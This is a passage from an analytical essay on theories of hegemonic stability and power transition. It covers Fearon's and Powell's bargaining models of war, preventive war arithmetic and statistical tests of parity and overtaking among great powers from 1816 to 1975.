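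Getting three of six periods right is about what guessing would achieve if every period had to count as either opening or closing. One of the three successes also has another explanation. In the 1870s, railways brought cheap grain from the American Midwest to Europe, and Germany, France and Italy raised tariffs in response. They might well have done so even if Britain had still been gaining on its rivals.

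The interwar years are the most damaging case for any simple claim that a dominant state brings order. In 1928 the American economy was more than three times the size of the next largest, and American income per head was about 50% higher than Britain's. Krasner partly defended the claim by arguing that the United States may not have been dominant enough in trade to open other countries' markets. Its share of world trade was only 26% above its nearest rival's, whereas Britain's had been about double its nearest rival's in the late nineteenth century. But this argument doesn't explain why the United States raised its own tariffs.

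The same distinction complicates the British case. Britain led in trade and finance, but by 1860 the United States already had a larger total output. Keohane noted that researchers were starting to doubt whether nineteenth-century Britain had been hegemonic in any meaningful sense.

Krasner saw that in all the failures, policy lagged behind power. Britain stayed committed to free trade long after it had begun to decline, and the United States remained protectionist long after it had become the largest economy. He suggested that governments change course only after a disaster, and that their earlier policies create interest groups that resist change. British free trade had strengthened the City of London and weakened the farmers who might have asked for protection. A century of American tariffs had built up industries that depended on them, and in Congress any group that wanted protection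 could get a hearing. The president gained more control over trade policy only after the Depression.

This is good history, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If the lag can be any length, a supporter can match almost any period of openness to some earlier period of dominance. Krasner later conceded, with Michael Webb, that nobody had yet analysed the lags systematically.

Webb and Krasner also checked what had happened since the 1970s, when Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner had all predicted more closure and instability. The world economy had clearly not broken down. World trade had kept growing faster than output, and international bank credit had risen from $12 billion in 1964 to $1,485 billion in 1985. But exchange rates had become less stable, and quotas and similar barriers covered 13% of American manufactured imports in 1983, up from 6% in 1980.

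This refutes the theory only if the United States was no longer a hegemon, which depends on whether its share of the industrial democracies' combined output was still large enough to count as dominance. That share fell until the early 1970s and then mostly held steady at about 40%.

### Can a group or an institution replace the leader?

Snidal's second objection was that the theory assumes, without good reason, that states can't act collectively. In the lending example, suppose the largest state's share has fallen to 25% and a second state's has risen to 25%. Neither will pay 30 alone for a benefit of 25. But if they split the bill, each pays 15 and comes out 10 ahead, and neither can safely drop out, because the other would then stop paying too.

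Snidal went further, using formal models to show that a leader's decline can produce a better and fairer result than its dominance did. A lone leader pays for more only when its own share of the benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose that enlarging the fund would cost another 30 and be worth another 60 to the world. A leader with 40% of the benefit would receive 24, less than the cost, so it would refuse to pay alone. If a rising state with 20% of the benefit paid 10, the leader could pay the other 20 and both would gain. A leader strong enough to maintain the fund alone may never look for such a partner.

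Cooperation without a leader is weakest in an emergency, which demands speed and trust. Kindleberger thought a 1961 arrangement for central banks to lend one another currency was nearly ideal for a crisis, but it faltered whenever markets saw that one of the main central banks was holding back. He thought the International Monetary Fund (IMF) decided too slowly to manage a crisis, and he joked that summits of the G7, the seven leading industrial democracies, produced little more than photographs.

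*From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* argues the opposite about the G7, which it treats as the group that stabilises the world economy. But the argument still relies on a few rich countries holding most of the economic power, and for much of this period the others were all allies or close partners of the United States. This is evidence that friendly states can share leadership, but rivals who fear each other's gains, as in the security version of the theory, would probably find it much harder.

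Robert Keohane named hegemonic stability theory in 1980, although he did not agree with it. In *After Hegemony* (1984) he accepted that American dominance had helped create the post-war economic institutions but argued that they could outlast it. Governments that meet regularly under agreed rules can see which of them keep their promises, and they expect to need one another's cooperation again. Keeping a working institution is also easier than negotiating a new one, so members have reason to maintain it even when no leader makes them.

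The best reply is that the United States was still the leader. Cohen recounts that the British scholar Susan Strange called America's lost hegemony a myth, and that Keohane eventually conceded that a book titled *After Hegemony* would have to be about the distant future. The survival of the institutions in the 1970s and 1980s is therefore little evidence that they could do without American support. The IMF did arrange a rescue after Mexico ran out of money in August 1982, but it had American money behind it. The Federal Reserve made a bridging loan of $1 billion and the American government bought another $1 billion of Mexican oil while the IMF arranged longer-term help.

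Eichengreen, however, found in his history of monetary systems that international negotiation and collaboration were central even when Britain or the United States was dominant. A leader may therefore have always needed partners, so the choice between one leader and a group may be less stark than the theory implies.

### From economic order to peace

All of this evidence concerns trade, lending and currencies. Neither Kindleberger's history nor Krasner's test examined whether economic order also makes war less likely.

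Some evidence suggests that a stable world economy helps keep the peace. The Nazis made large gains in the German election of September 1930, as the slump deepened. Germany and Japan responded to the collapse of world trade by building trading blocs in their own regions, and a government that cannot buy what it needs abroad has more reason to seize it. But the First World War followed a period of economic stability. From 1900 to 1913, trade grew faster than output in nearly every major economy, and the monetary system held together.

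Peace among allies may also have produced some of the economic order, rather than the reverse. Webb and Krasner emphasise that after 1945 economic cooperation was confined to countries on the American side of the Cold War. The United States protected these countries militarily and tolerated some of their trade barriers because it feared the Soviet Union. If so, the generosity Kindleberger admired may have owed as much to Soviet rivalry as to American dominance.

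### American leadership in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump announced a tariff of at least 10% on most imports, with higher rates for many countries. A few days later Stephen Miran, who then chaired his Council of Economic Advisers, said in a speech that American military protection and the dollar were global public goods and that other countries should help pay for them. He suggested that one way to do so was to accept the tariffs without retaliating. China retaliated, but in July Japan and the European Union each agreed to a 15% tariff on most of their exports to the United States.

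This is close to the coercive version of the theory. The response differed from that of 1930, when many countries retaliated, perhaps because Japan and the European Union could lose the American market and American protection. Paying to keep them was worthwhile as long as the charge was smaller than the benefit. A government could not sell a pure public good this way, because it could not exclude those who refused to pay.

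A tariff is an awkward way to collect the money, though. American importers pay it, and foreigners contribute only if they cut their prices or lose sales. It also restricts access to the American market, and an open market is one of the goods that a stabiliser is supposed to provide and the tariff is meant to fund.

He, Wivel and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding change in times of crises*, judge that Trump's foreign and trade policies may speed up American decline even though he intends them to restore American dominance. The fear is reasonable, but this effect has not yet been shown, and earlier forecasts of the same kind did badly. Cohen wrote in 1974 that the United States was no longer the dominant economic power. When Nixon broke with Bretton Woods in 1971, he also put a 10% surcharge on imports for four months, and world trade kept growing.

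Writers also disagree about what China would do if the United States stepped back. China defends many existing institutions, according to He and colleagues, who also report the liberal argument that institutions can survive the decline of the state that built them. El Cronista's *Cómo será la próxima crisis mundial sin un líder* is gloomier, arguing that China shows no willingness to take over and that weak demand at home leads it to push falling prices onto other countries.

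Both descriptions can be accurate, because defending an institution costs much less than doing a stabiliser's work. China can support the rules of world trade and still decline to buy the goods that other countries are desperate to sell. American tariffs affect the first function on Kindleberger's list, but they do not show whether the United States would still lend to foreigners in a panic, as it did to Mexico in 1982. Kindleberger thought a lender of last resort might have to act within hours, which would leave little time to bargain over terms.

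## What bargaining models say about equal, unequal and shifting power

Organski and Gilpin both expected a government to fight when war promised more than it cost. In the earlier example, a dissatisfied state had an even chance of winning rules worth 100 in a war that would cost it 30, for an expected gain of 20. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that this calculation does not explain why anyone fights. If the dominant power values the rules as highly and war would cost it as much, it can also expect only 20 from fighting. It could instead rewrite some of the rules so that the challenger gets 40 and it keeps 60, and both would do better than they could expect to from war.

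In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell compares the puzzle of war to one economists face over strikes, in which employer and union both lose money that an earlier settlement would have saved. A theory that says equal or unequal power causes war therefore has to explain how that balance of power stops two governments from making a deal.

### Why there is nearly always a deal

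In Fearon's example, two players can share $100 if they agree on a split. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If one player has an 80% chance of winning, fighting is worth $60 to that player and nothing to the other, and both still prefer any split that gives the stronger player between $60 and $100.

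Suppose state A would win a war with probability *p*, and that war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as shares of the prize. Both sides then prefer to war any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. A change in the balance of power moves this range but does not eliminate it.

Fearon needed three assumptions for this result. The first is that there is one true probability of victory, even if the governments don't know it. The second is that leaders don't seek risk for its own sake. He thought this was true of nearly all leaders, with Hitler as a possible exception. The third is that governments can divide whatever is in dispute. Some things, such as a throne, can't be divided, but governments can usually add money or other issues to a deal, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. Fearon accepted that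 nationalism had made territory harder to trade, though he attributed this to domestic politics rather than to the land itself.

He found two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to agree. They may know things about their own strength or resolve that they have good reason to hide or exaggerate, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal that nobody can enforce. Arguments about how evenly two states share power at a given moment mostly depend on the first problem, while arguments about rising and declining states mostly depend on the second.

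### Do near-equals misjudge each other?

Fearon quotes the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who wrote in *The Causes of War* (1973) that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." This became a standard argument for preponderance. A large gap in strength is hard to miss, so the weaker side gives way. But when two countries are nearly equal, each can believe it would win.

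The $100 game shows how this could work. Suppose that each side overestimates its own chance of winning by 25 percentage points. If the true odds are even, each side thinks it has a 75% chance, values war at $55 and refuses to accept less. Together they want $110, which is more than there is to divide. If the true odds are 90 to 10, the stronger side's estimate can only rise to 100%, so it values war at $80. The weaker side thinks it has a 35% chance and values war at $15. Together they want $95, so a deal is still possible even though both sides are prone to the same overconfidence as before.

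Fearon agreed that disagreements about relative power can rule out every deal, but he did not think Blainey had explained them in rational terms. Blainey blamed national moods and the ways countries avoid facing reality. Two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate of their relative power, so if they disagree, they must have different information, such as knowledge of their own troops' quality or their own plans of attack.

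The two sides must also have a reason not to share what they know, and they often do. A government that explains how it would win may help its enemy prevent it. A government that is bluffing will make the same threats as one that isn't. In one of Fearon's models, a state can announce how costly it would find a war before its rival makes a demand. The announcement changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, because a state that dreads war has an incentive to make the same announcement as one that doesn't.

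Little evidence suggests that governments learn about relative strength in the way this rational account requires. Fearon knew of no clear case in which an opponent's firmness had led leaders to lower their estimate of their chances of winning. Blainey's argument therefore probably works better as a claim about ordinary human overconfidence. Even then, war results from uncertainty, which does not always accompany equality. Two evenly matched neighbours that have fought several times may know each other's strength well, while an untested weapon can make even a lopsided contest hard to judge.

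### Matching benefits to power

Organski trusted preponderance for a simpler reason. He thought the stronger side could get what it wanted without fighting, and that the weaker side would be "plainly foolish to attempt battle." Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, pointed out that this holds only if the stronger side's demands stay the same. As a state grows weaker, it becomes more likely to accept any given demand, but its rival also demands more. Balance-of-power theorists stress the larger demands, and power transition theorists stress the greater readiness to give in.

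Powell built a model to weigh one effect against the other, and developed the argument in his book *In the Shadow of Power* (1999). Two states bargain over a territory by making offers and counteroffers, and either can attack at any time. Both know the odds of victory, so the disagreement Blainey describes cannot arise, but neither knows how heavily the other weighs the costs of war. Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it expects more from fighting, after costs, than it has now. Because war is costly, at most one of the two can be dissatisfied.

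If the satisfied state knew its rival's cost of war, it would concede just enough to prevent an attack. Since it doesn't, it must either concede more than necessary or risk an attack. Suppose two states each hold half of the territory, but one now has a 70% chance of winning a war for all of it. Powell assumes that each side's cost of war could be anything from nothing to the value of the whole territory, with every figure equally likely.

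If the satisfied state concedes nothing, its rival attacks whenever war would cost it less than 20% of the territory's value. The chance of this is one in five. Conceding another 10% of the territory would cut the risk to one in ten. The satisfied state will make some concession if it would find war very costly, but will risk war if its own costs would be low. Averaged over all the possible costs, the risk of war is 16%.

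In the general formula, the risk of war depends on the gap between a state's chance of victory and its share of the benefits. The risk equals the gap minus the square of the gap until the gap reaches one half. For larger gaps, the risk stays at 25%.

| State A's chance of winning | Risk of war if A holds 50% of the benefits | Risk of war if A holds 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 21% |
| 65% | 13% | 13% |
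| 80% | 21% | 0% |
| 95% | 25% | 13% |

Equal power is safest if the two states already share the benefits equally, but dangerous if A has most of them. The exact percentages depend on the assumed range of costs. Powell showed that war is still least likely when benefits match power if we make many other assumptions about costs and preferences, provided that the states do not seek risk.

This supports Gilpin's view that danger arises when power has shifted but the old arrangements have not. It gives much less support to the idea that preponderance keeps the peace, because a newly dominant state is also dangerous if its share of the benefits lags behind its power. The peace may also be harsh, since a state that could win 95% of the time is least likely to fight a neighbour that has kept only 5% of what they might have fought over.

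Powell's definition of dissatisfaction would help avoid the circular reasoning in Organski's theory, but he had no good way to measure each side's share of the benefits. He suspected that statistical studies of power and war contradict one another partly because they omit those shares.

The result also depends on how states bargain. Powell reports that in Fearon's earlier model, the balance of power had no effect on the risk of war. In that model, one state seizes what it wants and the other must accept the loss or fight, whereas in Powell's model any use of force means war. Powell's conclusion therefore applies better to negotiations over borders or rules than to sudden land grabs.

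Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2019), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, reached a similar conclusion about the gap between a side's military power and its political power, meaning its share of resources in peacetime. They also modeled the case where winning one war makes a state stronger in the next. Peace is then no longer guaranteed even if military and political power match exactly, because a state that would probably win has a reason to fight for a better position later.

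Suppose that a victory takes the stronger state halfway from its present share of power to complete control, and that the future counts for 90% as much as the present. The model's formula then gives two states whose military and political power both stand at 75 to 25 about a 6% chance of war. At 50 to 50 the chance is zero, and at 99 to 1 it is under half a percent. A moderate lead is therefore riskier than equality or near-total dominance. This version of the model is open to Fearon's objection because the two sides cannot negotiate. In a simpler version with negotiation and hidden strength, a larger gap still makes war more likely.

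### When a declining state should attack

Powell's 1996 model holds power fixed, so it can't explain why a state would fight because of what it expects to happen later. In Fearon's model of preventive war, two states divide a prize year after year while their strength changes. The rising state can offer good terms to avoid an attack while it is weak, but nobody can hold it to them once it is strong.

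Suppose that the prize yields 1 a year forever, and that income loses 10% of its value for each year's wait, a discount factor of 0.9. The whole prize is then worth 10. The declining state would win a war now with probability 0.7, and the war would cost it 5, so war now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 5 = 2. Next year its chance of winning will fall to *q* and stay there.

The rising state can offer at most all of this year's income, which is 1. From next year it will concede only enough to prevent an attack, which is the amount the declining state could then expect from war, 10*q* − 5. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (10*q* − 5) to the declining state today, and war is its better choice if *q* is below about 0.61.

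| Chance of winning from next year | What the declining state can then get | Value of peace today | Value of war today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 0.65 | 1.5 | 2.35 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.50 or less | 0 | 1.0 | 2 |

A fall of only nine points is enough to cause a war. At 0.61 the declining state would still be the likely winner, so war can break out without its rival overtaking it or even reaching parity. The declining state can also have reason to fight when it has no need to fear an attack, because, Fearon wrote, it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. One of his examples was the war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but control of so much oil would have given it great bargaining power.

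Raising the cost of war changes the threshold little at first. The declining state would attack when its chance of winning was about to fall below 0.67 if war cost it nothing, and below 0.61 if war cost it 5. The change is small because a higher cost makes fighting now less attractive but also weakens the state's threat to fight later, so it can expect worse terms in peacetime. If war costs 6 or more, the threshold disappears. War now is then worth no more than 1, which the declining state can get from a single year of the whole prize, so no future fall in its power makes war rational.

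A state that starts from a stronger position will attack to prevent a smaller decline. With a 90% chance of winning now and the same cost of 5, it would attack to prevent a fall of about seven points. With a 60% chance, it would not attack at all. This fits Copeland's claim that the dangerous declining state is usually one with clear military superiority, and it counts against the belief that a dominant power has no reason to start a war.

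The example makes strong assumptions: both governments know the odds and how they will change, each acts as a single decision-maker, and the rising state makes all the offers. It also assumes that victory settles the matter permanently, which real victories often don't. If the winner could hold the prize for only ten years, the prize would be worth about 6.5 instead of 10, and a 70% chance of winning it would not cover the cost of the war.

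The model also lets the rising state offer only one year's income at a time. If it could hand over a large sum at once, or give up some of its future strength, it might prevent war. In the example, it would only have to give up enough future strength to leave the declining state with a 65% chance of winning. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) showed that when neither side has hidden information, shifts in power never cause war if states can negotiate over the sources of their power. Governments have sometimes done this by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning arms programmes.

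This remedy works best for weapons and territory, because one government can surrender them and another can check that it has. It works less well for the shifts Organski had in mind, because a government can hardly promise to stop its economy growing. Concessions can also make the problem worse if they strengthen the state that receives them. In 1939 Stalin demanded small islands in the Gulf of Finland to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

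### Fast shifts and slow ones

In the worked example, a fall from 70% to 40% in one year causes a war, but the same fall spread evenly over ten years does not, because each year's loss is small enough for the rising state to offset with that year's income. Powell (2006) argued that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to a state that is close to building superintelligent AI.

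Shifts that large are rare. *Commitment Problems*, a chapter of online course notes on conflict data, examines pairs of neighbouring states and pairs that include a major power from 1816 to 2010. It reports that the ratio of the two countries' strength typically changed by about 5% from one year to the next. A larger shift in the following year went with a slightly higher chance of a military dispute, but the difference was too small to matter much in practice. This is a weak test of Fearon's argument because it uses the shifts that happened, not the ones leaders expected, and most of these disputes fell well short of war.

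Colin Krainin argued in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) that slow shifts can also cause war if they last long enough. For example, a rising state can put up with poor terms for years and then fight once it is strong. Suppose war would cost each side only 1, and the declining state's chance of winning will fall by six percentage points a year for ten years, from 90% to 30%. This time the declining state makes the offers, so it concedes no more than it must.

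War now is worth 8 to the declining state. The rising state could receive nothing for ten years and then fight a war worth 6 to it, an option worth about 2.1 today. Any peaceful deal has to give the rising state at least that much, which leaves less than 8 for the declining state, so the declining state does better by fighting now. If the decline stopped after one year, the rising state would settle for about 0.5, and a deal would be easy to find.

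A slow shift in power can therefore still lead to war, which matters because great powers usually rise over decades. But this happens only if fighting does little damage to each side. If the damage to each side were 2 instead of 1, a peaceful deal would exist even with the full ten years of decline.

### Why equality may be nothing special

Copeland objected that Organski did not explain why a rising state would choose to fight before it had finished rising, and none of these models explains it either. Kim and Morrow modelled both sides' decisions in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992). *War and Power*, a set of mathematics lecture notes, goes through their model step by step.

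The transition runs from time −1 to time 1, and the two states are equal at time 0. At any moment the rising state can demand better terms. If the declining state gives in, it will have to keep giving in as it weakens. If it fights, the balance of power on the day the war begins determines the terms for the rest of the transition. The declining state therefore has to weigh the better terms it could get by fighting early against the losses from war.

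For a declining state whose government neither likes nor dislikes risk, the last moment at which it will fight is 1 − √(12*C*/*γ*), where *C* is the cost of war and *γ* is the speed of the shift. At a speed of 0.6 and a cost of 0.1, the state stops resisting at about −0.4, well before its rival overtakes it. If the cost is 0.05, it stops at 0, the moment of overtaking. If the cost is 0.0125, it resists until 0.5, long after the overtaking. The formula doesn't change when the two states become equal. Kim and Morrow concluded that a predictable shift should have the same effect whether it brings the rising state to 70%, 100% or 130% of the declining state's capabilities.

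Once the declining state has stopped resisting, the rising state gets its way without a war, so it has good reason to wait. It will fight earlier only if it dislikes the present terms so much, or minds risk so little, that waiting seems worse. This partly answers Copeland and keeps a role for dissatisfaction, which Organski emphasized. The rising state is more willing to fight when it is growing slowly, because it has less to gain by waiting. But fast growth makes the declining state willing to resist for longer, which may be one reason it is hard to say whether a fast rise is more dangerous than a slow one.

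The model is less reliable on leaders' attitudes to risk. Kim and Morrow found that a more cautious declining state would usually resist for longer. *War and Power* shows that an equally reasonable formula for the state's preferences gives the opposite result across most of the range. The findings on the cost of war and the speed of the shift hold under either formula.

Kim and Morrow also denied that transitions cause the great wars that Organski and Gilpin set out to explain. They argued that no government starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. They also argued that states that foresee a shift in power will grant demands as the shift proceeds, so grievances should not build up for decades. In their view, a transition can cause a small war, which becomes a great one if other powers join. The Thirty Years' War began with a revolt in Bohemia, the First World War with an Austrian attack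 on Serbia, and the Second World War in Europe with a German attack on Poland.

They drew on Blainey to explain why wars that have spread last so long. Coalitions are often more evenly matched than the two original enemies, and a side that wins on one front may lose on another. Allies must agree among themselves before making peace, and no strong outsider is left to force an end to the fighting by threatening to step in. In this account, equality therefore matters mainly after the war has begun, because it makes a quick victory less likely.

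Kim and Morrow are probably right that most leaders don't intend to start a great war, but they go too far in suggesting that none would risk one. Fearon, who also doubted that fear of decline was enough to cause the First World War, wrote that German leaders in 1914 accepted a serious risk of a wider conflict because they feared Russia's growing strength. The alliances that could widen the war were well known. Kim and Morrow's statistical tests showed that measures of a state's power had to include its allies' support. A declining state that gains allies can delay the real transition until after its rival has overtaken it in national strength, but those allies may also turn a local war into a general one.

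### Does mutual destruction make equality safe?

Nuclear weapons make war far more costly than it was in the cases Organski used to build his theory. In the worked example, a cost of 6 was enough to rule out a preventive war over a prize worth 10, and the cost is much higher if both sides can destroy each other. Waltz and other defenders of nuclear deterrence have therefore argued that two nuclear powers can be equal, or one can overtake the other, without either having a good reason to attack.

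Jacek Kugler and Frank Zagare disagreed in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* (1990). They followed a nuclear rivalry through five stages, from clear superiority for the dominant power, through parity, to clear superiority for the challenger. Like Organski, they thought peace was secure while the dominant power was well ahead. They considered parity unstable because, although each side can do the other terrible harm, peace depends on how much risk a dissatisfied challenger is willing to take.

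Both arguments depend on how likely a war is to become nuclear. Suppose that, in the worked example, a conventional war would cost the declining state 2 and escalation would cost it another 100. If the chance of escalation is 3%, the expected cost of war is 5, and the state would still attack to prevent a large enough decline. If the chance is 5%, the expected cost is 7, and it would not attack. The threat of mutual destruction therefore protects well against a deliberate all-out attack, but less well against a war that leaders believe they can keep limited.

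Equality in numbers of weapons is also a poor guide to safety. A country with a tenth of its rival's warheads can deter an attack if enough of them would survive to destroy the rival's cities, while a country with just as many as its rival may fail to if a surprise attack could disarm it. Fearon explains why an advantage in striking first is dangerous. In the $100 game, suppose that either side has a 75% chance of winning if it attacks first and only 25% if it waits. Each would then need more than $55 not to attack, and no split of the $100 gives both that much. Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage often causes a war by itself, since the great powers had been at peace with the same weapons before July 1914, but it leaves less room for a deal when something else goes wrong.

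The most dangerous period may therefore come just before a challenger gains nuclear weapons that could survive an attack. The dominant power is about to lose much of its ability to coerce the challenger, and attacking it will soon be too dangerous. The Soviet Union passed through such a period without a war with the United States, which is some evidence that nuclear weapons make war less likely. Power transition theorists can reply that the Soviet economy never came close to the American one in size, so the Cold War did not include the kind of overtaking they consider most dangerous.

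## Statistical tests of parity and war

Powell suspected that statistical studies of power and war contradict one another partly because they leave out each side's share of the benefits. The studies also measure power differently. Two states that are equal by one measure can be far apart by another, so a test of whether equality makes war more likely depends on which pairs the researcher counts as equal.

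### Measuring power

The simplest measure of a country's power is its national output, the value of everything it produces in a year. Organski and Kugler (1981) used output to test power transition theory in *The War Ledger* because it reflects both the size of a population and its productivity. Output indicates what a government could draw on in a war, but governments differ in how much of it they can turn into taxes, soldiers and supplies. To predict who would win wars, Organski and Kugler found they had to add a measure of this political capacity.

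Most later researchers have used the index of six resources from the Correlates of War project, which collects data on states and wars since 1816. A country's score in a given year is the average of its six world shares:

score = (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + *s*<sub>3</sub> + *s*<sub>4</sub> + *s*<sub>5</sub> + *s*<sub>6</sub>) ÷ 6

All six shares count equally, which can produce odd rankings, as in this invented example.

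| Share of the world total | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending | 20% | 6% |
| Military personnel | 10% | 18% |
| Iron and steel | 10% | 8% |
| Energy | 15% | 8% |
| Population | 5% | 22% |
| Urban population | 6% | 16% |
| **Score** | **11%** | **13%** |

B scores higher, although A spends more than three times as much on its armed forces. A has 85% of B's score, so a researcher using the usual 80% threshold would put the two at parity. In a similar real case, China passed the United States on this index in the 1990s, when its economy was only about a tenth the size of the American one at market exchange rates.

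*The Balance of Power and War* describes a newer measure, which Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020. They start with national output and subtract the cost of keeping the population at bare subsistence, because a government cannot spend that part on weapons. Suppose two countries each produce $1 trillion a year, but one has a billion people and the other has 100 million. If subsistence costs $700 a person, the populous country has $300 billion left over and the smaller one has $930 billion, about three times as much.

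According to the same chapter, the measures correlate strongly, so choosing one over another is unlikely to make a massive difference. This is probably true of studies that include every pair of states, because most pairs are so unequal that the same state is stronger by any measure. The correlation is less reassuring for studies of parity and overtaking, which depend on pairs of similar strength, where a small change in measurement can move a case from one category to another.

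### Organski and Kugler's twenty cases

Organski and Kugler compare power transition theory with balance-of-power theory and the theory of collective security. Collective security holds that all other states should unite against any aggressor, so, like power transition theory, it treats a very unequal distribution of power as safe and a roughly equal one as dangerous. Only power transition theory gives special importance to one state overtaking another, so a test that looked only at equality could not distinguish between these two theories.

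Their test covered 1860 to 1975, in spans of about two decades. They looked at pairs of "contenders", roughly the three or four strongest states of the day, and counted only the largest wars between great powers, which in this period were the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars.

| Power of the two contenders | Cases | Cases with a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of one over the other | 4 | 0 |
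| Parity, no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Parity, with overtaking | 10 | 5 |

All five wars occurred in cases with an overtaking, but 20 cases are too few to support a strong conclusion. If the five wars had been distributed at random among the 20 cases, none would have fallen in the four cases of preponderance about 28% of the time, so the table is weak evidence that preponderance keeps the peace. Even if each of those four cases had carried a 50% chance of war, all four would have stayed peaceful one time in sixteen.

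The evidence that overtaking is dangerous is stronger. All five wars in the table occurred in the ten cases of overtaking, which would happen by chance only about 1.6% of the time. But the other five overtakings did not lead to a major war, and the table has no measure of satisfaction with the status quo that might explain the difference.

The 1.6% figure also depends on the cases being independent, which they are not. Only four wars qualified, so at least one of them accounts for two or more of the five cases. Once Germany was at war with Russia in 1914, it was far more likely to be at war with Britain too. If the five cases amounted to three independent events, all three would fall among the overtakings by chance about 11% of the time. The same pairs of states can also reappear in successive periods, with the same quarrels.

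A single classification error could also weaken the result. If better output figures showed that neither state had overtaken the other in one of the five pairs that went to war, chance would produce a result at least as lopsided about 10% of the time. The historical output estimates are rough enough to make such an error possible.

### Before or after the overtaking

In Organski and Kugler's figures, the world wars came after Germany had overtaken Britain, whereas Organski had first argued that they came shortly before. Organski and Kugler put more emphasis on how fast the challenger was growing.

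This timing is also a problem for their prediction that the weaker side attacks, because Germany was by then the stronger of the two. They could reply that Germany was weaker than all its opponents combined, but their table compares single states, not alliances.

William Thompson came to the opposite conclusion about timing in *Succession Crises in the Global Political System* (1983), finding that challengers had fought before they overtook the leader. The choice of measure probably explains much of the disagreement. Thompson's work with George Modelski relied mainly on naval strength, and Modelski required a world power to have at least half of the world's large warships. Houweling and Siccama point out in *Escalation to world war* (1992) that states reached that position only during the wars that Modelski and Thompson call global wars. In 1914 Germany's navy was still smaller than Britain's.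 The same war can therefore come after a challenger has overtaken the leader in economic output but before it has done so at sea.

Houweling and Siccama suspected that the naval argument was circular. If researchers identify global wars partly by the concentration of naval power that follows them, they will inevitably find that global wars concentrate naval power. Organski and Kugler's timing has a different weakness, because governments did not calculate national output in 1914. German and British leaders could see steel mills, trade figures and battleships, but they could not have known what year one economy passed the other. If wars follow overtakings at a regular interval, it must be because overtaking is correlated with something leaders did notice.

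### More pairs of great powers

Houweling and Siccama (1988), in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, raised serious objections to Organski and Kugler's procedure and repeated the test with different data, compiled by Charles Doran and Wes Parsons. They divided 1816 to 1975 into eight periods of roughly twenty years so that the dates of wars would not influence the periods' boundaries. They left out most of the years of the two world wars, which is sensible because those wars themselves changed the ranking of the powers.

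They counted two states as unequal if their shares of power differed by 20% or more, and they recorded any war with a major power on each side. The results below cover all pairs of major powers and, separately, pairs among the three or four strongest.

| Power of the two states | War among all major powers | War among the strongest three or four |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 17 of 75 (23%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
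| Equal, no overtaking | 4 of 18 (22%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Overtaking | 12 of 26 (46%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

Pairs of states that stayed equal in power fought about as often as unequal pairs, so there is no sign that either a steady balance or steady preponderance keeps the peace. The risk of war was roughly twice as high in periods when one state overtook the other. Organski and Kugler had found this pattern only among contenders, while Houweling and Siccama found it among all the major powers.

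The pattern held when the definition of equality was narrowed to a gap of 10% or 5%, although this left only ten equal pairs in one version and two in the other. Among the strongest states, chance alone would put at least eight of the eleven wars in the overtaking group about 5% of the time. The cases are even less independent than before, because one large war can produce many warring pairs. The First World War, in which Germany and Austria-Hungary fought Britain, France, Russia, Italy, Japan and the United States, could account for up to twelve of the 33 warring pairs in the table.

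One coding rule also helped the theory. If a state became a major power with a higher score than an existing major power, Houweling and Siccama treated it as having overtaken that state. China joined the group in 1950, the year its troops began fighting the Americans and the British in Korea. All three countries therefore appear in a list of states that had both a transition and a war in that period. But China counted as overtaking other states because it was reclassified as a major power, not because its steel output or population had suddenly passed theirs.

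The periods are long enough to confuse cause and effect in other cases too. If a war began in the second year of a period and one state overtook the other in the eighteenth, the case would count as support for the theory even if the war had caused the overtaking. Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino have argued that war leads to overtaking more often than the reverse. Houweling and Siccama acknowledged the problem, calling their design rather primitive and noting that nobody had a theory of how long states take to respond to a shift in power.

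They were less cautious about what the exceptions meant. In their test of whether states fought any other leading power, 14 of the 20 that had gone through a transition did, compared with 2 of the 8 that had not. They attributed most of the six peaceful cases to the Holy Alliance, a conservative pact that included Russia, and to nuclear deterrence. Each explanation is reasonable, but exempting cases after seeing the results makes the theory look more accurate than it was. A fair test would apply the same exemptions to allied and nuclear states throughout the data.

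Doran had a rival explanation that fitted the same data at least as well. He thought the danger came at critical points in a single state's rise and fall, such as the peak of its relative power or the moment when its growth begins to slow, whether or not it was overtaking another state. This is close to Copeland's view that leaders become dangerous when they realise that the future will be worse than they had expected. By Houweling and Siccama's count, a war followed in 11 of 20 cases with a critical point and in none of the 16 cases without one. Some of that fit may come from hindsight, because a peak is much easier to identify decades later than at the time.

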